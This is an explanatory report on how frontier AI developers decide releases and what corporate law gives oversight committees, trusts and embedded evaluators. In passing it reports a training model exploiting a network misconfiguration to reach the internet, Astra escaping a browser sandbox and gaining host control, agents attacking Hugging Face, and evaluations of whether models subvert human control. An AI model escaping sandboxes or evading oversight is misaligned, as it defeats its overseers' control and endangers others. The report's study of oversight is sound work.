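# Independent oversight bodies and the validity of deployment decisions at frontier AI developers

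## How a release is decided, and the company law behind it

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, decide for themselves when a model is ready for use. Deployment means putting a model into use after training and testing, whether the users are the developer's own staff (internal deployment) or outsiders (external deployment). The deployment decision is the company's decision to permit this. In most companies, management makes this decision alone, as it would for any other product. Because a sufficiently capable model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, some developers have also given an oversight body a say. An oversight body is a board, committee or trust that checks management's decisions but does not manage the company itself. OpenAI's is a committee of its nonprofit parent's board, and Anthropic's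 is a trust that can elect and remove a majority of the directors.

An oversight body's influence depends partly on timing, because a developer can easily reverse some steps in a model's lifecycle but cannot reverse others. It also depends on company law, which determines who may act for a company and which of its documents bind those people.

### From training to published weights

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The external stage covers access for a few chosen organisations, general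 release, and publication of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and that anyone with enough hardware can run. These steps differ a good deal in how reversible they are.

Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, went through this process shortly before OpenAI published the account. In August, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached Critical, the upper of two capability thresholds in the company's safety rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any activity involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), it also suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two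 weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The decision at this stage is whether training may continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run. It calls a full "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration.

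*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in November to cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room becomes unavailable, every request for output fails. But stopping a job does not recall what has already left the sandbox. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's November post, a model in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It now holds that frontier training should have no live internet access.

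According to ITHome, employees using a model internally can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, so OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. The company can still withdraw access. In a July 2026 post, OpenAI described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. OpenAI could reverse the deployment cleanly because few people had the model and someone was watching it. Pausing access would not have recovered confidential data if the model had already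 sent it to an outside address.

Before deploying Astra externally, OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate it, which is still testing even though outsiders do it. Giving selected customers access is deployment, but the developer knows who they are and can close their accounts. After general release, the developer can still take the model down because it runs on servers the developer controls. Raj reports that OpenAI's external service already has systems for doing so. OpenAI can also decide not to release a model, and it held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

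A developer cannot take down text that users have already collected. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* covers people who train a second model on the first model's outputs without permission, which copies its abilities but not its safeguards. The model's hidden reasoning is the most useful material for them. In OpenAI's own automated attack tests, attackers recovered this reasoning in an average of 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% with the updated safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra. The first version was therefore vulnerable while in use, and the later fix protects only later outputs. The tests do not establish that anyone outside OpenAI recovered the reasoning.

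A developer that publishes a model's weights loses all control over the model, because each copy runs on somebody else's machine. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) listed the difficulty of stopping a model's capabilities from spreading as one of the basic problems in governing frontier AI. For Astra, OpenAI instead put the weights under additional protection and encryption.

### Who takes the decision

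OpenAI's release process has four steps, and its general structure is common. Staff evaluators test the model. According to Campus Technology, their evidence on Astra showed that it combined previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the host computer. The evidence also showed that Astra used a second set of flaws, in a hardened operating system, to move from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, making it the first model to receive that designation.

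The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the later steps in the chain. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a deployment needs, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board committee for safety, "provides oversight of these decisions", which is weaker than a requirement that the committee consent to them. The November post is less definite about the advisory group's role, since OpenAI's determinations only "may be reviewed" with it. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) had given the SSC more than oversight, announcing that it could, along with the full board, delay a release.

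Everyone above the evaluators depends on what they find and report, so it matters who the evaluators are and whether they keep their jobs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Safety policies as promises

The Preparedness Framework is a frontier safety policy, meaning a developer's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or deployment. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the core of such a policy. The company assesses risks, sets thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each threshold, and is prepared to pause if they are not in place. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared several developers' policies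 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that their shared features include internal or external oversight and a procedure for updating the policy.

Because of the second of these features, a policy by itself is only the company's own promise, and the company can change it. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said it would continue to develop only models that scored "high" or below once safeguards were in place. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the scores. A model at the High threshold, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, now needed safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. A Critical model, which could open new routes, needed them during development as well. Whether the old rule would have stopped Astra depends on how OpenAI would have scored the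 model with its safeguards on, which nobody outside the company can check. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI presented the revision as a tightening, and it may be one, but the company has the same power to loosen the framework.

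Legislation can give part of such a policy a firmer legal basis. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further safeguards reduce it, and it records why it accepts the risk that remains. The framework covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal ones only in some cases, where the concern is a model that gets around oversight. OpenAI brings material changes to the framework before the SSC and the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but the text does not require their consent. *Frontier AI Regulation* had already argued in 2023 that government intervention would be needed to ensure compliance with standards, and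 had considered enforcement powers for regulators and licences for developers.

### Boards, officers and the documents that bind them

Limits on who may act for a company come from company law, not from the company's promises to the public. For OpenAI and Anthropic this is mostly Delaware law, because OpenAI's nonprofit parent, its main for-profit company and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations. Both developers have their headquarters in San Francisco, but American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, such as the powers of its directors, wherever it does business. OpenAI also runs some of its operations through other kinds of company. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider in the European Union. The rules for Delaware corporations do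 not apply directly to either.

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute (Delaware Code, *§ 141. Board of directors*), the board manages the company or directs its management, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* calls this perhaps the most important provision in corporate law. Stockholders ordinarily elect the directors but do not run the business. Officers, such as the chief executive, run the company from day to day, with the titles and duties that the bylaws or the board give them. They normally have the authority to release a product, so a model can reach the public without a vote of the directors.

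A board may also delegate work to committees, which must consist of directors. A committee can exercise nearly all the board's powers, to the extent that the bylaws or a board resolution allow, but it can never change the bylaws. A group of senior staff such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is therefore not a board committee in this sense, however influential its advice. A committee of a parent's board also does not acquire the powers of the subsidiary's board under this provision. The SSC belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, so its power over a release by the for-profit company must come from another source.

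For a committee to act at a meeting, a majority of its members must be present and a majority of those present must vote in favour, unless the company's documents set other numbers. For it to act without a meeting, all the members must consent in writing or electronically, so a supportive message from the chair does not, on its own, count as the committee's consent.

The documents that contain these rules rank in a fixed order, with the charter (or certificate of incorporation) first, then the bylaws, then board resolutions. The higher a document ranks, the harder it is to remove a rule from it.

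| Document | Who can change it | What it typically contains |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The board and the stockholders together | Classes of stock, rights to elect directors, limits on the board |
| Bylaws | The stockholders, and the board if the charter allows | Meetings, committees, officers |
| Board resolution | The board | Single decisions, a committee's mandate, an officer's authority |
| Frontier safety policy | Whoever the company chooses | Tests, thresholds, safeguards |

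Unlike the lower documents, the charter can move a power from the board to somebody else, since section 141(a) makes an exception for charter provisions, and it can entitle one class of stock to elect particular directors. Anthropic's trust relies on this kind of entitlement to elect directors.

Directors also owe fiduciary duties. Lumen Learning defines a fiduciary as a person who holds power for another's benefit. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* names two duties, loyalty and care, which directors owe to the corporation and its stockholders, and explains that courts defer to the business judgment of directors who observe them. The statute also protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from officers, employees or properly chosen experts. Directors therefore do not breach their duties merely because a release turns out badly, particularly if the test reports they saw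 were reassuring.

In an ordinary company, directors have a duty to act in the stockholders' best interests (*Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors*, 2023). Anthropic and OpenAI's main for-profit company are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' returns with a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the business affects. This allows directors to delay a lucrative model for the sake of safety, but does not require them to get anyone's permission before releasing one. A nonprofit parent has no stockholders, so its directors do not have to strike this balance and must instead serve its charitable purpose. It can control a for-profit subsidiary by choosing the subsidiary's directors.

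### Approval, validity and use

People who argue over a contested release tend to conflate three questions: whether a binding rule required someone's approval, whether the decision to release was legally valid, and whether the model is in use. A lawyer answers the first two from documents and statutes, while an engineer can answer the third by checking the servers.

Suppose the bylaws of Larch, an invented Delaware developer, forbid external deployment without the consent of the board's four-member safety committee. On Monday one member emails the chief executive that the test results look fine, and the chief executive releases the model. The committee has not consented, because one member cannot act for all four. Thousands of people are using the model by lunchtime, but whether the decision to release it was valid is a separate question. The decision might be void, meaning it never had legal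 effect; voidable, meaning it has effect until a court or an entitled party sets it aside; or valid, even though the chief executive broke a rule in making it.

On Wednesday engineers take the model offline to repair a fault, which does not change its legal position. On Friday the full committee meets and approves the release. This later approval, called ratification, may cure the defect, but the model stays offline until an engineer restarts it. If the consent rule had appeared only in Larch's published safety policy, the chief executive would have broken a public promise on Monday, but company law would not have required the committee's consent unless the board had also adopted the policy by resolution.

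## What makes an oversight body independent

An oversight body's independence depends on its relationship with the people whose decisions it checks. Larch's safety committee could have met, voted properly and still provided no real check if its members owed their seats to the chief executive. Independence depends on who appoints the members, who can remove them, who pays them and funds their work, and whether they have business dealings or friendships with managers. It also matters whether the body has its own staff and lawyers or relies on the company's, who report to management, and whether it hears directly from the people who test the models or sees only what management selects.

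An oversight body's members can have secure positions without being independently appointed, or the reverse. The US president appoints federal judges but cannot dismiss them, so a judge can rule against the government without risking the job. By contrast, if outsiders elect a committee member for a single year, anyone with influence over the next election can punish the member for a critical vote.

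In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend that an oversight body have funding the company cannot withdraw, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and control over its own membership. They draw on their experience as members of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions to leave up or take down posts. The Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions, and by the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its 300-odd recommendations at least in part. Yoshino and Lemos are assessing their own institution. Meta can also restore a post that it wrongly took down, whereas a developer cannot recall published weights.

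Some definitions of independence include the power to make binding decisions. Power and independence are easier to assess separately, because a body can have either without the other. For example, a university laboratory that publishes damaging findings about a model is independent of the developer but cannot stop the release, while the developer's chief executive can stop it but is not independent.

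### The formal tests

The most familiar formal test of independence in the United States is in the rules of Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange, which require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The board decides which directors qualify, but the rules automatically exclude some people, including anyone the company employed within the past three years or paid more than $120,000, apart from board fees, in any twelve months of that period. Neither exchange checks whether a director understands the business or sees its test results. The rules apply only to listed companies. Anthropic was planning to become one in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

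Both exchanges make an exception for controlled companies, in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors or independent committees on pay and nominations, but it still needs an independent audit committee. The usual justification is that a majority holder can protect its own interests. That protection does little for the public unless the holder's interests match the public's, so the exemption matters at a company like Anthropic, where a trust elects most of the directors.

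Delaware courts consider whether a particular director could decide a particular matter on its merits, rather than applying a checklist, so a person may be independent for one decision and not for the next. In *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), Oracle had appointed two Stanford professors to investigate claims of insider trading against some of its directors. The professors had their own lawyers and produced a report of more than 1,000 pages. The court still found that they had not shown their independence, because the accused directors included another Stanford professor and people with substantial ties to the university as donors.

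In March 2025 Delaware amended section 144 of its corporation statute, bringing the courts' approach closer to the exchanges'. If the board of a listed company determines that a director meets the exchange's criteria, courts now presume that the director is disinterested in a transaction to which the director is not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption. Ties like those at Stanford therefore count for less in the transactions the amendment covers, which are mainly dealings between a company and its own directors, officers or controlling stockholders. Releasing a model is not normally a dealing of this kind. A court would be more likely to examine the directors' independence if a release went wrong, stockholders sued on the company's behalf, and the court had to decide whether the board could judge the claim impartially.

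### Three difficult members

The same payment can disqualify a director under the NYSE's independence rules but not under Nasdaq's. Suppose that Larch lists its shares, has annual revenue of $10 billion, and appoints the finance chief of an insurer to its safety committee. The insurer has revenue of $5 billion and pays Larch $300 million a year for access to its models. Nasdaq disqualifies a director if the payment exceeds 5% of the recipient's revenue, or $200,000 if that is more. The payment is 3% of Larch's revenue, so it is within Nasdaq's limit. The NYSE sets its limit at 2% of the revenue of the director's own firm, or $1 million if that is more. The payment is 6% of the insurer's revenue, so the NYSE would disqualify the finance chief.

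Neither percentage measures how badly the insurer wants Larch's next model. If the insurer has planned a new claims system around that model, its finance chief has a reason to want an early release even when the payments are small. A Delaware court could consider this, but the exchanges' numerical limits don't cover it.

A director who sits on the boards of both a parent company and its subsidiary can also pass the exchanges' independence tests, because ordinary board fees do not count against independence. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) that such a director owes the same duty of good management to both companies. These duties may conflict if the parent is a charity and the subsidiary a business, since delaying a release can serve the charity's purpose but lose money for the subsidiary's investors. Sitting on both boards gives the director a better view of the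 subsidiary, but a director who voted for a release on the subsidiary's board would be reviewing their own decision on the parent's safety committee. This is a concern at OpenAI, where the two boards overlap.

The third member is a professor of computer security who owns no Larch shares, has never worked for the company and knows nobody there. She passes every formal test of independence, but she depends on management for the information on which she votes. On the evening before the vote, management sends her twenty slides of test results, and she cannot tell which results it left out. Section 220 of Delaware's statute gives directors a right to inspect the company's books and records for purposes related to their role. Trustees and outside advisers who are not directors do not have that right, and even a director must know what to look for.

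### What studies of boards and banks found

Much of the evidence is about the number of directors without business ties, which is easier to measure than the quality of what those directors read. Bhagat and Black (2002), in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, studied 934 large US companies. They subtracted the share of insiders on each board from the share of independent directors and compared the result with several measures of long-term performance, including profitability and stock returns. Companies with low profits tended to make their boards more independent, but companies with more independent boards did not perform better afterward.

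The study is good evidence against treating independent directors as a general cure for poor management, but weaker evidence about safety, because it measured financial performance. A board that did its job by blocking a profitable but dangerous release might look worse on those measures.

*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) offers a possible explanation for why outside directors show no average effect on company performance. Companies normally choose their own boards, so it is hard to tell whether the board affects performance or the reverse. To isolate the board's effect, the researchers studied companies that had to add outside directors under new rules introduced after the Enron scandal. They estimated how hard each company was for outsiders to understand, using measures such as the number of financial analysts who followed it and the accuracy of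 their forecasts. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where they could not. Frontier AI developers are probably in the second group, since their most important models are unreleased and many of their test results are confidential.

Who appoints the directors also seems to matter. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen studied directors of large US companies who had joined the board after the chief executive took office. The larger these directors' share of the board, the less the chief executive's job depended on performance and the higher the chief executive's pay. This held even for directors who counted as independent under the usual definition. The study supports giving the power of appointment to someone other than the chief executive, though it does not prove that the newcomers felt loyal to the chief executive.

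The closest parallel to a safety function comes from banking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at a little over 70 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. The index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. A cautious culture may explain some of this by producing both careful lending and a powerful risk officer, and that possibility is hard to rule out.

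The banking result suggests that AI developers should give their safety staff seniority and a direct route to the board, in addition to recruiting independent directors, but it does not show how much risk this would remove. Banks can check a risk officer's judgment against long records of loan losses. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophic harm, and there are too few frontier developers for a similar statistical study.

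### Evaluators inside the company

An oversight body that cannot rely on management's slides can get information from outside evaluators. Most evaluators have tested models from outside the developer, with limited access, before release. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to its systems and staff. Embedded evaluators can give an oversight body evidence that management did not prepare, but they are not an oversight body themselves because they do not approve releases.

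In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what* cited two unnamed people who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in negotiations on 5 October, because they feared that trade secrets would leak. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

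Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

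Redactions can still remove much of the evidence from a published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. It estimated from about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.

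The access produced a disagreement that outsiders would not otherwise have heard about. METR read the private version of the August risk report and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An oversight body would want to know that before a deployment decision. McCandlish described this work as separate from the September pledge, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the new embedded arrangement works.

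Anthropic's criteria for an independent evaluator rule out holding equity in the company under review or depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties of this kind. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a commercial reason to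 keep a partner happy. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it uses access and computing credits that the developers provide.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four assessors:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would detect it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months.
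- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.
- Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, in a pilot lasting six weeks.
- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI may also ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, which are the ones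 a reader would most want to know about before a release. Transluce is taking no payment, and it will report which requests OpenAI declined.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose a refusal to confirm. These rules would give an employee reason to hesitate before privately warning an assessor about a manager.

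Critics argue that this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed able to speak to employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The newsletter thezvi welcomes the pilots but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. It also reports that three safety researchers regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, ostensibly over sharing information in an outside collaboration.

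Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms the assessors have published support much of the criticism. The article also describes a practical limit on outside investigations. When two METR staff members and another researcher investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face, they had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Wider access would not have solved this problem without more time and staff.

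OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both replies are consistent with the critics' main point, because assessors who must ask for access do not have the same access as employees.

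Transluce's agreement with OpenAI gives an oversight body, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a direct role. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the SSC, and if that fails, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. The SSC will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so it will have evidence that OpenAI's managers did not write, although OpenAI decided which models and documents Transluce could examine. The two organisations intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027. OpenAI's description of it, quoted by thezvi, includes information on how test results inform release decisions.

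## Powers an oversight body can hold over a release

If Transluce's unredacted findings alarm OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whether a release stops depends on the committee's powers. An oversight body may have the right to be told about a release, advise on it, delay it, veto it or approve it, or to dismiss the people who decide. The table orders these powers from weakest to strongest and lists what management may do under each. Each row assumes that the body has only that power and that a binding document, such as the bylaws, grants it.

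| Power | If the body objects | If the body is silent | If management never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be informed | May release | May release | Breaks the duty to inform, but needs no answer |
| To advise | May release | May release once the body has had its chance to comment | Breaks the duty to consult, but need not follow advice |
| To delay | Must wait, then may release | May release | May release, unless the rule requires notice first |
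| To veto | May not release | May release | May release, unless the rule requires notice first |
| To approve | May not release | May not release | May not release |
| To dismiss those who decide | May release, at the risk of their jobs | May release | May release, at the risk of their jobs |

### From information to dismissal

The other powers depend on timely information, since a committee cannot veto a release that it learns about only afterwards. If Larch, the invented developer, tells its safety committee about a model a month before release, the members can question the evaluators and argue with the chief executive. If they find out a day after release, they can only ask Larch to withdraw the model, which achieves little once the weights are published.

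An adviser has a right to be heard, but the company doesn't have to follow its advice. Yoshino and Lemos would strengthen the adviser's position by requiring the company to respond publicly to each recommendation, so that customers and regulators could see its reasons for any refusal. Confidential advice puts much less pressure on management because outsiders don't know when it has been rejected.

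The usefulness of a power to delay depends on what the committee can do with the time. If Larch's committee orders a 30-day wait because a model may be able to break out of a browser, engineers can use the month to test for this and repair the safeguards. But management can still release the model when the wait ends, even if the tests go badly. A delay that lasts until the committee is satisfied works much like a veto because it has no fixed end date.

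The US Constitution contains both a veto and an approval right. While Congress is in session, the president must veto a bill to stop it, because an unsigned bill becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays. A Supreme Court nominee needs the Senate's consent, so the Senate can block a nominee by not voting, as it did with Merrick Garland in 2016.

An overworked or divided committee lets releases through if it holds a veto, but delays them, including harmless ones, if its approval is required. A useful veto also needs a rule that management must give notice of a release and wait for a set period. A developer that ships small updates every week could not practically seek approval for each, so it would probably limit the approval right to major releases or to models above a capability threshold.

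That limit creates a weakness, because somebody has to decide whether a release is major. If Larch's management decides, it can call a much more capable model an update and never ask the committee. Yoshino and Lemos recommend that an oversight body apply standards that the company cannot change for day-to-day convenience. The most important standard for an approval right is the one that triggers it, and the right is more secure if the committee itself can decide whether a model meets that standard.

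The power to dismiss decision-makers affects a release only indirectly. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a power of this kind over the company's directors. A body that can replace the decision-makers can influence every decision they make, including those that no approval rule covers, and it can install successors who will withdraw a model. The table places dismissal last for this reason, but the ranking is open to dispute because dismissal takes time and cannot stop a release on the day it happens. A trust that can replace only directors has even less direct influence, since the new directors must then overrule or replace the officers.

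### Counting the votes

A committee's power also depends on how many members must attend (the quorum) and how many must agree. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of members must attend and a majority of those present must agree, so two members of Larch's four-member committee can decide for the whole committee when only three attend.

Suppose two members support a release and two oppose it. Under an approval right they vote on whether to approve it, and under a veto they vote on whether to stop it. A tied motion fails, so the tie blocks the release under an approval right but lets it proceed under a veto.

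| Who attends | Approval right | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 of 4 approve: no release | 2 of 4 veto: release |
| All but one opponent | 2 of 3 approve: release | 1 of 3 vetoes: release |
| All but one supporter | 1 of 3 approves: no release | 2 of 3 veto: no release |
| The two supporters only | No quorum: no release | No quorum: release |
| The two opponents only | No quorum: no release | No quorum: release |

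With everyone present, the same split among members blocks the release under an approval right and allows it under a veto. Members can also stay away as a tactic. Under an approval right, two opponents can block a release if both stay away, but if only one does, the release goes through. Under a veto, two supporters can prevent the committee from acting by staying away.

An abstention has the same effect as a vote against the motion, because the member still counts as present. If three members attend and one votes for, one votes against and one abstains, the motion fails because only one of the three supported it. The abstention therefore blocks the release if the committee holds an approval right, but allows it if the committee holds a veto. Larch could break ties by giving the committee's chair a second vote, but Delaware law requires a charter provision for that.

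Majorities on a full board can be just as fragile. If a nine-seat board has five independent directors and four who side with management, the independent directors win 5–4 when everyone attends. If one of them is absent, the vote is 4–4 and neither side can pass anything. A tied motion to stop a release leaves the officers free to proceed, since they normally need no board vote. If two independent directors are absent, management's side wins 4–3 and can pass its own motions.

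Directors can attend by telephone or video, but under Delaware law they cannot send a substitute to vote. A vacant independent seat has the same effect as an absence and can last for months. The company could avoid the problem by requiring the consent of a majority of the independent directors in office. Three of the five would then have to agree regardless of attendance, so absences would make a release harder to approve.

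### An adviser at Axon and a court at Meta

Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that could only advise. In 2019 Axon followed the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its cameras. In the spring of 2022 it consulted the board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted 8–4 against it.

On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, objecting that the company had ignored the vote and added a kind of live surveillance the board had not had time to consider. Axon was able to go ahead even though the board had rejected one version of the plan and had never voted on the other.

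If the board had held a veto or an approval right, its 8–4 vote would have ended the trial. For the larger plan, an approval right would have required Axon to return to the board for consent, whereas a veto would have worked only if the board had learned of the new plan and voted against it in time.

Axon paused the project within days of announcing it. The resignations probably contributed, but the announcement had also drawn heavy public criticism, so their effect is hard to isolate. Advisers who resign to exert influence also lose the chance to advise on the next product. The earlier success did not last, since police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras with facial recognition in December 2025.

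The charter of Meta's Oversight Board requires Meta to comply when the Board rules that a post must stay up or come down, unless doing so would break the law. When the Board recommends a change of policy, Meta must respond publicly but may decline. In 2023, the Board reviewed a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence. Meta obeyed the Board's order to remove the video but refused its recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months.

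Meta's policies affect far more posts than any single Oversight Board ruling, but the Board can only recommend changes to them. By the Board's count, Meta adopts most of these recommendations at least in part, so advice can be effective when a company must answer it in public. However, the Board had no power to stop Meta from ending its American fact-checking programme and loosening its rules on hateful content in January 2025. In April the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights.

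A body with the same division of powers at an AI developer might decide whether a chatbot may keep giving a particular answer, but not whether the next model goes on sale. Yoshino and Lemos want oversight at AI companies to start before a catastrophe. Such a body would need broader powers than the Oversight Board and would have to act earlier, because the Board reviews decisions that Meta has already made.

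### What the White House Accord gives a board committee

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

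*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent committee of the board of directors supervises the other three layers.

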